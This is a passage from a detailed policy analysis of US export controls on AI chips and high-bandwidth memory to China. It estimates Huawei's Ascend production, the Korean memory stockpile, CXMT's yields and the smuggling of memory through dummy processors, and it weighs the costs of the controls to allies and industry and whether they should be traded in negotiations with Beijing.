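The Affiliates Rule could affect chip plants more than chip designers. If a listed Chinese manufacturer opens a plant under a new company, the existing equipment controls restrict tools for that plant only if it makes advanced chips. The Affiliates Rule would also restrict supplies for plants that make older chips, and BIS would not have to prove what a plant produces. When BIS suspended the rule, it estimated that it would receive 245 fewer license applications over the year. That is more than three times the 75 a year it had expected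 from the HBM control, the new red flags and the new foreign direct product rules combined.

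## Have the measures limited China's supply of AI chips?

Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI processors, made roughly 800,000 of them in 2025 and may make 1.5 million in 2026. The controls have not stopped Chinese production, but they have made high-bandwidth memory (HBM) very scarce. About half of the 2026 processors probably contain slower memory, because Huawei cannot get enough HBM. Much of its HBM came from South Korea in the last weeks before the US ban took effect.

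### The stockpile of Korean memory

BIS gave companies four weeks, until the end of December 2024, to comply with the HBM control. SemiAnalysis estimates that Samsung supplied 11.4 million stacks directly to China, 7 million of them in those four weeks. Other suppliers and indirect shipments bring the total to 13 million. Samsung had memory to spare because it had struggled to sell HBM for Western AI processors, and Chinese buyers had known for months that restrictions were coming.

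The grace period greatly weakened the control in its first year. Huawei's main processor in 2025, the Ascend 910C, needs eight stacks, so 7 million stacks are enough for 875,000 processors before manufacturing losses, more than all the AI processors Huawei made that year. BIS knew about the risk of stockpiling, since it had put its 2022 chip rule into force without consultation partly to prevent it.

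The 13 million figure comes from SemiAnalysis's own industry research, which outsiders cannot easily check. The research group Epoch AI starts its calculations from the same number, so its results do not independently confirm it. Teardowns give evidence of where the memory came from, but not of how much was supplied. TechInsights took apart several 910C processors and found older HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix, according to Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025).

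Analysts also disagree about how long the stockpile would last. In September 2025, SemiAnalysis expected China to run out of foreign HBM by the end of that year. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up the last of it during 2026. The later date fits better with AI Frontiers' report that Huawei was still relying mainly on stockpiled Samsung HBM in early 2026.

### From stacks to processors

Dividing 13 million stacks by eight gives 1.625 million 910Cs, which SemiAnalysis rounds to 1.6 million. Huawei could not build that many, because other companies took some of the memory and packaging ruins some good stacks. It also used part of the stockpile in an older processor, the 910B, which needs four stacks. Epoch AI allows for all of this when it estimates how many more 910Cs the stock could support at the start of 2026:

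| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei's share of the stockpile | 13 million × 80% | 10.4 million stacks |
| Stacks in the 910Bs already built | 300,000 × 4 | 1.2 million |
| Stacks in the 910Cs already built | 610,000 × 8 | 4.9 million |
| Stacks used up, if 80% of packages work | 6.1 million ÷ 0.8 | 7.6 million |
| Stacks left | 10.4 million − 7.6 million | 2.8 million |
| Further 910Cs, if 80% of packages work | 2.8 million × 0.8 ÷ 8 | 280,000 |

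The result is sensitive to the assumptions because it depends on the difference between two large numbers. If Huawei had received 70 percent of the stockpile instead of 80, it would have had enough memory for only 150,000 more processors, and with 90 percent, enough for 410,000. Epoch AI then adds 150,000 to its own figure because it thinks smuggled memory replaced part of the stockpile in 2025. The total for 2026 is 430,000 910Cs.

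### Who makes Huawei's own memory?

Huawei says it has developed its own HBM for its next processor, the Ascend 950, which comes in two versions. The 950PR has 128 GB of memory with a bandwidth of 1.6 terabytes per second (TB/s), and the 950DT has 144 GB and 4 TB/s. According to TrendForce, the memory is called HiBL 1.0 in the 950PR and HiZQ 2.0 in the 950DT. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei has not disclosed how it makes the memory or what packaging it uses, and TrendForce notes that Huawei has not said where the memory comes from.

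Epoch AI thinks the memory in Huawei's 950PR is closer to LPDDR, the memory used in phones, than to HBM. A purported photograph of the processor shows the memory too far from the computing dies for HBM, and the bandwidth is only half that of the 910C. The US control does not cover ordinary LPDDR, and the Chinese DRAM maker CXMT produces a lot of it. Huawei sells the 950PR for prefill, the reading of the prompt, which needs less bandwidth. Using LPDDR-like memory in it would be a sensible way to save scarce HBM for the 950DT.

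There is more doubt about the 950DT, because its 4 TB/s does require HBM. The possible Chinese suppliers are CXMT, a smaller company called XMC, and a consortium led by Huawei that includes the memory maker Fujian Jinhua. But Tom's Hardware's *Huawei backs HBM memory manufacturing in China to sidestep crippling US sanctions* describes the consortium as developing HBM2 for mass production by 2026, and HBM2 is far too slow. The 950DT has places for four stacks, so each must deliver about 1,000 gigabytes per second (GB/s), compared with 307 GB/s for HBM2.

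In late November 2026, *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (Downing, 2026) reported that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume, although Huawei was shipping what it called its own. This may be because Huawei designs the memory and buys some or all of the dies from others. Two days later, *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (TechNode, 2026) reported that Huawei would present a design that fits twice as many data pins into the same area as the Korean companies' current products. The design may show Huawei's skill, but China's shortage is in manufacturing HBM.

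### CXMT's first HBM3E

CXMT is the most likely source of large quantities of Chinese HBM. According to The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips*, the company had begun making small amounts of HBM3E by about the end of August 2026. This was a big step, since CXMT had started mass-producing HBM2 only around 2024.

Details reported in October were less impressive. *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) relays a Reuters report in which two unnamed people said that 20 to 30 percent of CXMT's HBM3E met its specifications, compared with about 70 percent at SK Hynix. CXMT had sent samples to several Chinese chip designers and expected to begin limited production within two months. EconoTimes' *CXMT Starts Limited HBM3E Production* (2026) names two recipients, Cambricon and Alibaba's chip unit T-Head. The small quantities The Information reported in August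 were therefore probably trial output.

At a yield of 25 percent, CXMT gets 2,500 good stacks from every 10,000 it attempts, enough for 625 processors with four stacks each. SK Hynix would get 7,000, enough for 1,750 processors. CXMT therefore needs almost three times as much material and factory time per good stack, which helps explain why one of Reuters' sources expected its memory to cost more than foreign products.

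The difference in skill may be smaller than the difference in yields, because faults add up as a stack gets taller. If all the losses came from stacking eight dies, CXMT's 25 percent yield would mean that it added each die successfully about 84 percent of the time, compared with about 96 percent for SK Hynix's 70 percent yield. Some losses surely happen elsewhere, but a modest improvement at each step could raise CXMT's yield quickly.

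CXMT's HBM3E may also be too slow. In tests, it performed more like SK Hynix's older HBM3, according to one of the people. Four HBM3 stacks at their maximum speed provide about 3.3 TB/s, less than the 4 TB/s that Huawei advertises for the 950DT. If Huawei uses CXMT's current memory, it may have to sell a slower processor or use only the fastest stacks, which would further reduce the usable supply.

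### Memory that arrives inside weak processors

Some Korean HBM still reaches China despite the ban. The Information's *How Smugglers Get Expensive Memory Chips to China from South Korea* describes how exporters attach the memory to a very weak processor and ship the package as a processor. Buyers in China then remove the memory and discard the rest. This trade uses a loophole that the December 2024 rule left in how packages combining memory and a processor are classified.

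*HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) repeats the main claims of that article. A broker in Shenzhen said that a unit of HBM3E cost about $4,000 in China, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier. Huawei has asked some customers to find their own memory, and has told some that its next flagship, the Ascend 960DT, will largely use memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Both Korean companies said they comply with the export rules, and SK Hynix said it had not supplied Huawei since 2020.

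The price suggests an extreme shortage of HBM. Epoch AI assumes that a 950DT sells for around $20,000. At $4,000 each, its four stacks would cost $16,000, leaving $4,000 for the logic dies, packaging, testing and profit. Buyers are also willing to pay for stacks to be removed even though many crack or warp in the process, which they would have little reason to do if Chinese factories could supply enough HBM.

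The quantity is unknown. The Information relied heavily on anonymous dealers, gave no shipment volumes and acknowledged that the full extent was unclear. Epoch AI made a rough estimate from the published revenue of two Samsung distributors that SemiAnalysis had accused of taking part in a similar trade. It treated revenue above the normal level as smuggling and divided that excess by an assumed price of $15 per gigabyte. For 2026, this gave enough memory for 80,000 of Huawei's 950DTs. Epoch AI calls the estimate "highly speculative", and the assumed price is an obvious weak point, because at $30 per gigabyte the same revenue would represent half as much memory.

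SemiAnalysis thought in September 2025 that this scheme had ended, since the distributors' revenue had returned to normal. If The Information is right, others have continued the method or copied it. Tom's Hardware's *AI chip smugglers exploit trade control loophole* asks whether the practice counts as smuggling if each export is technically legal. BIS could argue that such exports are illegal under the existing text, since it is hard to claim that processing is the "dominant function" of a package whose processor nobody wants to use.

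### Logic dies from Taiwan and China

The logic dies that Huawei obtained from TSMC through Sophgo could have supplied every Ascend processor it made in 2024 and 2025, although Huawei also used dies from the Chinese foundry SMIC. SemiAnalysis estimates that TSMC's deliveries through Sophgo came to about 2.9 million dies. It puts Huawei's production at 507,000 Ascend processors in 2024, mostly 910Bs with one die each, and 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 910Cs with two. If all the others had one die, the processors from both years contained about 2 million dies. Even if one package in five had failed, Huawei would have needed only about 2.5 million.

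SMIC may now be able to make more dies in a year than Huawei obtained through Sophgo in total. SemiAnalysis conservatively estimated that SMIC could process 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and below by the end of 2025, and 60,000 in 2026. A wafer has the area of about 106 910C dies. If SMIC used 20,000 of those wafers a month for the 910C and got only 20 good dies from each, it would make 4.8 million dies a year, enough for 2.4 million processors. SMIC has so far used a much smaller share of its capacity for Ascend dies, partly because smaller phone chips are more profitable at its poor yields.

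SemiAnalysis's figures for SMIC are inconsistent. It expected SMIC to make enough dies in 2025 for 1 million 910Cs and almost 500,000 910Bs, but elsewhere says Huawei could have built 1.175 million processors that year, using dies from all sources, if it had enough memory. Both figures are well above the 805,000 processors that SemiAnalysis expected Huawei to finish, so the inconsistency does not affect its conclusion that dies were not the main constraint.

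The loss of TSMC has affected the quality of Huawei's processors more clearly than their number. Epoch AI notes that Huawei shrank each computing die from about 665 square millimetres in the 910C to about 400 in the 950, probably because too many of the large dies SMIC makes are faulty. SMIC's best mass-production process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest processors. By Epoch AI's figures, the 950DT has roughly half the computing power of Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022.

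SemiAnalysis also believed in September 2025 that Huawei was still using shell companies to get some chips from TSMC, including data-centre CPUs (general-purpose processors) and network switches. If so, SMIC would have had more capacity to make AI dies. SemiAnalysis offered much weaker evidence for this than for the Sophgo dies, which several teardowns confirmed.

### How many Ascend processors does Huawei make?

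The estimates differ a good deal, and some count only one model:

| Source | Year | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | 2024 | 507,000 processors | Its own industry data |
| SemiAnalysis | 2025 | 805,000 processors, including 653,000 910Cs | Its own industry data |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 800,000 processors | Its own estimate |
| Bloomberg's unnamed sources | 2025 | About 300,000 910Cs | Half of Huawei's target for 2026 |
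| Bloomberg's unnamed sources | 2026 | About 600,000 910Cs; up to 1.6 million Ascend dies | Huawei's plans |
| Epoch AI | 2026 | 1.5 million processors | A model of the memory from each source |

The Bloomberg figures in IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* imply that Huawei made less than half as many 910Cs in 2025 as SemiAnalysis estimated. SemiAnalysis also mentions a reported total of only 200,000 Ascend chips, which it considers far too low. The real number for 2025 is therefore less certain than the close agreement between SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI suggests.

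The figures for 2026 also differ. The 910C and both versions of the 950 contain two computing dies each, so Epoch AI's figure of 1.5 million processors would require 3 million dies, almost twice the number in the plan that Bloomberg reported. Huawei may have raised its target since 2025, or Bloomberg's sources may have counted dies differently. Epoch AI cites a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million units in 2026, but this expectation does not show how many Huawei actually made.

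Epoch AI's model divides the 2026 total by the source of the memory:

| Processor | Number | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably similar to LPDDR |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled Korean HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM from CXMT and XMC |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Only 750,000 of these processors use HBM, slightly fewer than Huawei's total for 2025. SemiAnalysis had predicted that Huawei would make fewer processors in 2026 without more foreign HBM. By Epoch AI's figures, SemiAnalysis was right about processors with HBM but underestimated Huawei's willingness to use other memory. It had considered LPDDR unsuitable for leading language models and for serving them at scale.

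The number of processors therefore overstates the growth in what they can do. If each 910B has half the bandwidth of a 910C, combined memory bandwidth rises from about 2.3 million TB/s for the processors that SemiAnalysis counted for 2025 to about 3.9 million TB/s for the 2026 mix in Epoch AI's model. That is an increase of about 65 percent, compared with 86 percent for the number of processors.

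The model's estimate of 240,000 processors with Chinese HBM now looks like its most doubtful part. Epoch AI based it on SemiAnalysis's estimate that CXMT would devote 30,000 wafers a month to HBM in 2026, up from 5,000 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI assumed that CXMT would reach this rate only at the end of 2026, and that five months would pass between starting a wafer and finishing a processor. Together, these assumptions cut the estimate by three quarters. Even so, 240,000 is hard to reconcile with reports that in late October CXMT was still preparing for limited production of HBM3E. CXMT and XMC could have supplied the older HBM3 instead, but that is doubtful too, because Downing reports that no Chinese company makes HBM in volume. Without these processors, Huawei's total would be 1.26 million.

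Either total is small compared with Nvidia's. Epoch AI converts processors into H100 equivalents based on computing power. Huawei's 1.5 million processors are equivalent to 880,000 H100s, and the 5.9 million that Epoch AI expects from Nvidia in 2026 are equivalent to 23 million. Huawei's total is less than 4 percent of Nvidia's, and no more than 6 percent even at the edges of Epoch AI's confidence intervals.

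Chinese companies can also buy AI processors from Cambricon and other Chinese designers, and some can buy from Nvidia. CNAS calculated that the US cap would allow Nvidia to export 850,000 H200s to China. An H200 has the same computing power as an H100, so if Nvidia exported that many, China would receive nearly as much computing power as Huawei produces in a year.

### Is memory or logic the scarcer input?

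SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI both identify HBM as the limit on Huawei's production. Their conclusions are not fully independent, because Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis's estimates of CXMT's wafers and the same stockpile figure. Other evidence is consistent with their conclusions. Sources told Reuters that Chinese designers could not get enough advanced memory to raise output. In September 2026, Huawei, Cambricon and two other Chinese designers raised their prices by 20 to 50 percent as memory costs rose. According to SemiAnalysis, China asked the United States to relax its HBM controls during the 2025 trade talks but did not ask for access to TSMC or lithography machines.

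Huawei's own decisions are perhaps the best evidence that it is short of HBM. It designed half its output around slower memory and asked customers to find HBM stacks themselves, which a company with plenty of HBM would be unlikely to do. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Huawei admitted in September that it could not meet demand. The admission alone does not identify the missing part, but a shortage of dies would affect the 950PR as much as the 950DT, because both use the same computing die. Huawei began mass production of the 950PR months before the 950DT, which suggests that the missing part was memory.

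Logic will probably matter more as Chinese memory production grows. Epoch AI compares Nvidia with a hypothetical Huawei that uses only Chinese HBM and divides the gap in computing output into two parts:

| Year | Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM | Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte | Combined advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 73 times | 2.7 times | About 200 times |
| 2028 | 11 times | 9 times | About 100 times |

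In 2026, nearly all of the gap comes from memory. By 2028, Huawei's weaker logic dies would account for almost as much of it as memory. The 2028 forecast depends heavily on the specifications of an Nvidia processor that is not yet on sale, and on CXMT devoting 100,000 wafers a month to HBM. Epoch AI also assumes that Huawei can get enough logic dies and packaging to use all this memory, so its production figures for Huawei would be too high if either runs short before memory does.

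### How much of the shortage comes from these rules?

The ban on HBM exports was almost a year old in November 2025, when the Shenzhen broker said a unit of HBM3E cost several hundred dollars. By the time the price reached $4,000, the ban had not changed, but Chinese companies had used up much of their stockpile and memory had become scarce around the world. *How bad is the memory crunch?* (Moon, 2026) reports that prices have risen so much that some new phones may contain memory taken from old ones.

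Comparing prices inside and outside China isolates the effect of the ban better than looking at the increase over time. TrendForce cites sources who say that HBM on China's grey market typically costs several times what foreign buyers pay. Suppose a stack that cost $500 everywhere a year ago now costs $1,000 abroad and $4,000 in China. The global shortage would explain $500 of the increase in China, and the difficulty of getting memory into the country would explain the other $3,000. The $1,000 figure is only illustrative, and foreign prices would be higher if Chinese companies could legally bid for the same memory.

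The global shortage would also have limited what China could buy without the ban. SemiAnalysis calculated that Huawei could make more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if it had memory for all the logic dies China could produce. At 128 GB each, 5 million 910Cs would need 640 million GB of HBM. Nvidia's 5.9 million processors would need about 1,700 million GB if each had 288 GB, as its current top models do. Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia takes 52 percent of the world's HBM. On these figures, Huawei would need about a fifth of world production. Even Nvidia is reducing the memory in a future processor because of cost and limited supply. Without the ban, Huawei would probably have made many more processors with HBM, but fewer than 5 million.

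Equipment controls, some of them from the same December 2024 package as the HBM ban, explain part of CXMT's slow start. Hess (2026), in *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market*, links the company's decision to start production at such low yields to China's memory shortage and to restrictions on importing important machines. But CXMT had bought years' worth of tools in 2024, according to SemiAnalysis, and could still get advanced machines for making the vertical connections in HBM from Japanese suppliers. Epoch AI also lists the machines that align and bond wafers as free of export controls. Inexperience could therefore explain as much of the low yield as missing equipment does, and in that case CXMT will improve with practice even if the controls stay in place.

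For logic dies, the older equipment controls have had the most visible effect, because they keep SMIC from buying the lithography machines it would need to match TSMC. TSMC had already stopped the Sophgo deliveries in October 2024, before the foundry rule of January 2025. The rule's effect is the orders that other intermediaries did not place or that foundries refused, and nobody has published a count of those. More dies from TSMC would not have added many processors in 2026, because Huawei lacked the HBM to go with them, but better dies would have let it get more computing power from each HBM stack.

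The November 2026 rule could affect the supply of Chinese AI chips through the phone market. SemiAnalysis pointed out in 2025 that SMIC could devote more capacity to AI dies because Chinese phone makers such as Xiaomi and Oppo could order their processors from TSMC. Those companies now need a US license for such orders. If they turn to SMIC instead, they will compete with Huawei for the same 7 nm production lines.

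## Are the measures worth their costs to the United States and its allies?

The shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that holds Huawei back also guarantees buyers for any Chinese company that learns to make it. Critics worry that the United States is building up its own competitor at the expense of South Korean and Taiwanese companies. China has also sought relief on HBM in trade talks, so American officials have to decide whether to ease the control in exchange for concessions.

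### Do the controls strengthen China's chip industry?

At a House hearing in April 2026, Charles Wessner, a senior adviser at CSIS, said of chipmaking equipment and materials that "Chinese firms have made substantial progress in overcoming the effects of controls". According to S&P Global (2026), he thought that tighter controls without more domestic investment would cost American companies revenue that they spend on research: "You cut revenue by 20%, you've cut R&D by 20%." Chinese state media go further and present the controls as helping China. Global Times' *China urges US to correct erroneous practices* (2026) links to a commentary with the headline "Higher walls, stronger innovation".

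A ban could help a Chinese producer by raising memory prices. Suppose, for illustration, that CXMT and SK Hynix each spend $200 on every HBM stack they attempt. At yields of 25 and 70 percent, roughly what Reuters' sources reported for HBM3E, a good stack costs CXMT $800 and SK Hynix $286. If stacks sell for $500, CXMT loses $300 on each good one and has little reason to continue. At $4,000, the price a broker in Shenzhen quoted, it earns $3,200. Profits anywhere near this size would pay for a lot of practice making HBM, and the ban keeps SK Hynix from competing for them.

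But China was funding a memory industry long before the United States restricted HBM exports in December 2024. It set up a national chip investment fund in 2014, and the city of Hefei helped found CXMT in 2016. A third round of the national fund, worth 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), followed in May 2024. That round may partly have been a response to the US chip rule of 2022, but the first could not have been. CXMT had also started making HBM2 before the HBM restrictions. The US government itself has accused China of aiming for "dominance" in semiconductors, in the title of a trade investigation to which the Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), the main American chip trade group, submitted comments.

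After December 2024, CXMT moved on to HBM3E and Huawei announced its own memory. The AI boom gave every memory maker a reason to invest in HBM, so the timing does not show that the ban caused either step. In the example above, CXMT would still earn $200 a stack at a price of $1,000, and the global shortage alone might produce that price.

Ordinary DRAM is a better comparison. Chinese companies can buy it freely from Samsung and SK Hynix, yet CXMT had 10 percent of the world market by the second quarter of 2026, so China built a sizeable memory company without a ban to shield it from imports. An estimate of how much the ban has added to Chinese HBM production would depend on whether CXMT moved production to HBM faster than its Korean rivals did in the same boom, and on when it approved the budgets and ordered the machines. Spending approved before the ban could still have been a response to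 it, because Chinese companies had expected it for months.

Huawei has reportedly told customers that a future processor will largely use Samsung and SK Hynix memory, which suggests that it would return to Korean suppliers if the ban were lifted. CXMT would then lose its most important potential customer. If Beijing made Huawei buy from CXMT instead, that would be good evidence that China's self-sufficiency policy does not depend on the ban.

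The ban probably speeds up Chinese HBM development somewhat, but it also reduces the memory that China has in the meantime. Suppose China would have made competitive HBM in 2032 without the ban and will make it in 2029 with it. The United States gets about four years, from 2025 to 2029, in which China is short of HBM, and gives up three years in which China would still have depended on Korean suppliers. Someone who expects the most consequential AI systems before 2030 would accept that exchange, but it looks much worse to someone who expects the competition to last decades.

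Some members of Congress blame loopholes for the lack of better results. In a letter about the December 2024 rule, the House Select Committee on China quoted a CSIS report's statement that US controls have "both helped and hindered PRC firms", and questioned why BIS would design them that way. The committee has a point, because a control with loopholes can give China the incentive to build its own industry without denying it much. For example, the four-week grace period for HBM gave Chinese companies notice that they would need domestic memory, and time to stockpile enough Korean memory to keep producing while they developed it.

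*SIA Public Comment on FDP IFR* (2025), the Semiconductor Industry Association's response to the December 2024 rule, says that the "small yard" of restricted technologies has grown much bigger and that customers around the world are turning to non-US suppliers. The association and other trade groups had written to President Biden in January 2025 that stricter HBM controls could "cede market share to global competitors", according to a news report reposted on the forum SemiWiki.

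The argument that export controls shift sales from American companies to foreign competitors is weaker for HBM than for most products. The three leading suppliers are all subject to the US rule, so a Chinese buyer cannot avoid it by switching from Micron to Samsung. Only Chinese competitors gain, and they are still struggling to make HBM. The argument is stronger for chipmaking machines, because BIS largely exempts Dutch and Japanese machines that can replace American ones.

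### Who pays?

#### Memory makers and foundries

When the HBM control took effect, Samsung had the most to lose because it had stacks it could not sell for Western AI processors. SemiAnalysis estimates that Samsung sold 11.4 million stacks directly to China. At $200 each, those sales would have been worth about $2.3 billion. The control ended them, though Samsung received some of the income early because customers rushed to buy before the deadline.

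By 2026, however, memory was scarce everywhere, so a Korean company could sell most of the HBM it could not sell to Huawei to other buyers. It now loses mainly the higher price it could have charged if Huawei were also buying. Based on figures from SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI, Huawei could have used about a fifth of the world's HBM in 2026, and a customer of that size would have pushed prices up for everyone. Nvidia and the other permitted buyers pay less without that demand, so part of South Korea's loss is probably a gain for American chip designers.

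The foundries may find it harder to replace their Chinese customers. A plant equipped for 16 nm chips cannot simply switch to making 3 nm chips for Nvidia, so it needs other customers who want the older process. Reuters' report on TSMC's halted orders, which The Straits Times carried, gives no figure for lost sales. Reuters expects the rule to hit Chinese designers of alternatives to Nvidia's processors particularly hard, which is what BIS intended. The packaging companies lose the work that would have followed from the halted orders.

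In its response to the foundry rule, *SIA Public Comment on January 16 IFR* (2025), the Semiconductor Industry Association said that American chip companies spend about 20 percent of their revenue on research and earn about 70 percent of their revenue from customers abroad. At that research ratio, a company with $10 billion in revenue that lost a fifth of its sales would cut research from $2 billion to $1.6 billion. But South Korean and Taiwanese companies would have made most of the sales that the memory and foundry rules block, with Micron the main American exception. Wessner's remark about research applies more directly to American toolmakers, which lose orders under the equipment controls.

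#### Chips for phones, televisions and cars

The November 2026 rule is hardest to defend for ordinary chips. Nikkei Asia, as relayed by InternetUA, notes that manufacturers still widely use 14 and 16 nm processes to make chips for cars and consumer electronics. The rule does not ban these chips, but a Chinese designer has to wait for a license or redesign its product. A missing $10 chip can hold up a $400 television, so a delay can cost much more than the chip. Companies and consumers outside China will bear some of that cost.

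BIS answered this objection in January 2025 by saying that the three ways to overcome the presumption would "exclude the substantial number of low-risk transactions" that the rule might otherwise catch (quoted by the law firm WSGR). Since November, Chinese designers have been unable to use any of the three. The remaining justification is that foundries cannot reliably tell a harmless Chinese order from a disguised one. This concern is reasonable for a die that could be half of an AI processor, but not for a television chip with 2.7 billion transistors and no fast connection to other dies.

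#### The industry's comments

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the foundry rule as an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public can comment on it. The docket lists 15 comments (BIS, 2025). The Semiconductor Industry Association's submission is detailed, but the association is an interested party whose members include almost all of the US chip industry and nearly two-thirds of the non-US industry.

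Besides exemptions for small chips and prototypes, the association asked BIS to treat all subsidiaries of an approved packaging company as approved. Otherwise, it argued, foreign competitors would "simply backfill the business" with no benefit to security. This argument is convincing for an American company's plant in Malaysia but less so for a plant in China, where local staff could come under pressure to give false transistor counts. The association wanted a count from such a plant to be valid if the approved parent company vouched for it.

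The Semiconductor Industry Association had also objected to several of the red flags in the December 2024 rule. Under one of them, suppliers should investigate a new customer if it shares senior managers or leading engineers with a company on the Entity List. The association said that these people's names are often hard to find and that customer-screening services do not include them. It wanted BIS to add suspicious companies to the Entity List instead. But relying on the list would not have stopped Sophgo, which was not yet on it when it placed its orders.

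The association had a better case for asking whether a written assurance from the customer would be enough. It also pointed out that BIS had not defined "physically connected" in the red flag about bridges and tunnels between chip plants. A company that ships parts from abroad may never see the building, so it could miss a bridge that a company installing its machines on site should notice.

Another complaint was that BIS consulted too little. The Commerce Department announced in January 2024 that it would revive an advisory committee of exporters, but more than a year later it had not appointed any members. BIS has a good reason not to consult widely on a ban before it takes effect, because buyers would stockpile, but the committee could still have reviewed existing rules for errors. The drafting mistakes in the foundry rule suggest that BIS needed the help.

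#### Small designers

Applying for the approved list takes roughly the same work for a start-up as for Nvidia. If lawyers and record-keeping cost $100,000, that is 5 percent of revenue for a designer that earns $2 million a year and an insignificant share for a large one. A designer also cannot control how long BIS takes to review its application.

Kevin Wolf, a former head of export administration at the Commerce Department, said BIS's extension of the application deadline let allied designers continue "without having to worry that their status will run out in 180 days". Others quoted by S&P Global saw the extension as a sign that BIS had fallen behind. Jason Oxman, head of the Information Technology Industry Council, asked Congress to give the agencies "the staff, resources and mission clarity they need" and backed a proposed $215 million increase in BIS's budget. More staff would reduce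 the burden on legitimate designers without weakening the rule, since much of that burden comes from waiting for BIS.

#### Allied governments

South Korea bears much of the cost of the HBM control but has no formal say in it. It also has no exemption like the one Japan and the Netherlands have for chipmaking machines. The trade association, which describes US chip controls as "often unilateral", wants Washington to coordinate them with other supplier countries.

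Coordination among countries would take time, and any one of them could hold out for better terms. A US rule may also suit the South Korean government, which then does not have to impose its own ban on a major customer. This is a guess about the government's motives. The arrangement works only as long as South Korean companies think the security reasons are genuine.

Singapore is one of the five countries that BIS singled out in November. Its prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said it could facilitate US checks on how companies use AI chips and would not let them circumvent export controls, according to a headline in The Straits Times. Singapore's large data-centre industry needs American processors, so the country has strong reasons to cooperate whatever it thinks of the rule.

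Even supporters of strict controls accept that they can burden allies too heavily. In *Moolenaar* (2026), the chairman of the House Select Committee on China considers the foundry rule worth its burden because it addresses a kind of diversion that has already happened on a large scale, pointing to the "millions" of dies that Huawei obtained through Sophgo. But he also welcomes the decision not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, because of the risks that rule posed to American technology exports to allies and partners.

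### Should the United States bargain over the controls?

In August 2025, the Financial Times reported that Chinese officials had told experts in Washington that Beijing wanted the HBM controls relaxed as part of a trade deal. Free Malaysia Today's account of the report, *China wants US to relax AI chip-export controls for trade deal* (2025), says Beijing was worried about the controls' effect on Huawei's AI chips. Semafor's *China pushes for looser chip controls in US trade talks* (2025) quotes an unnamed insider who told the Financial Times that "relaxing these controls would be a gift to Huawei and SMIC".

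Beijing's request to end the ban is hard to reconcile with the claim that the controls mainly help China, because a government that benefited from the ban would have little reason to use bargaining power to end it. The two are consistent if the ban hurts Huawei now and helps CXMT later, but in that case Beijing apparently cared more about the harm to Huawei.

The Trump administration kept the HBM ban but has been willing to make deals over other chip controls. Around the time of China's request, Nvidia and AMD reportedly agreed to give the US government 15 percent of their revenue from chip sales in China. CSET's *Nvidia, AMD Reach Deal to Give US a Cut* (2025), a notice from a Georgetown University research centre, describes this as softening controls "in exchange for financial concessions". Such a payment does nothing for security, because it does not make the chips any less useful to the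 Chinese military. The administration also suspended the Affiliates Rule during the trade truce.

China responded more strongly to the November 2026 rule than it had in June, after BIS moved to close loopholes. BIS put the rule into force on November 19, the day President Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. Two days earlier, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun had called it "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" (Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026)). The Commerce Ministry said the rule went against the consensus between the two leaders and promised countermeasures if Washington insisted on "going its own way" (Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026)). In June, the ministry had urged the United States to "correct its erroneous practices" but had not threatened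 to retaliate.

China can retaliate by restricting mineral exports. On December 3, 2024, the day after BIS released the HBM control, China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in electronics and military equipment. It later suspended the ban, but the suspension was due to expire in November 2026, according to China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026). Retaliation could therefore harm American companies that have nothing to do with HBM.

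The HBM ban is losing value, which is one argument for lifting it in exchange for minerals. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead in usable HBM to shrink sharply by 2028 as Chinese production grows. If CXMT will eventually make the ban irrelevant, the United States could get more for lifting it now than in three years. A reliable supply of minerals for American weapons would also improve security, so the deal would not simply exchange security for money.

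China's current need for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) makes the export ban a valuable bargaining chip, but it also means that lifting the ban now would do the most damage. Relief would also be difficult to reverse. The stockpiling of late 2024 showed that even a short relaxation could supply Huawei for many months after a deal collapsed, although Samsung has less memory to spare today. The United States could stockpile minerals during the same period, but that would not recover the HBM already shipped to China.

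A deal could also make the next control harder to enforce. Washington tells South Korean companies to give up sales because advanced AI could help China's armed forces. If it then lifted the ban in return for lower tariffs or larger purchases of American goods, those companies would have reason to think they had given up revenue for an American trade advantage. Such a deal would also support China's complaint that the United States uses national security as a pretext, and China would learn that it can get controls lifted by withholding minerals.

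These objections are strongest when the United States eases the controls in exchange for revenue or a summit, and much weaker if it trades one security measure for another and can check that China complies. Semafor reports that experts thought Trump might see the chip limits as a way to get a meeting with Xi.

Ng (2026) lists AI chips and export controls among the big disputes that remained after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. China Money Network reports that Trump told Xi there would never be a problem while the two of them were in charge. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) cites analysts who think the new chip restrictions could test the truce.

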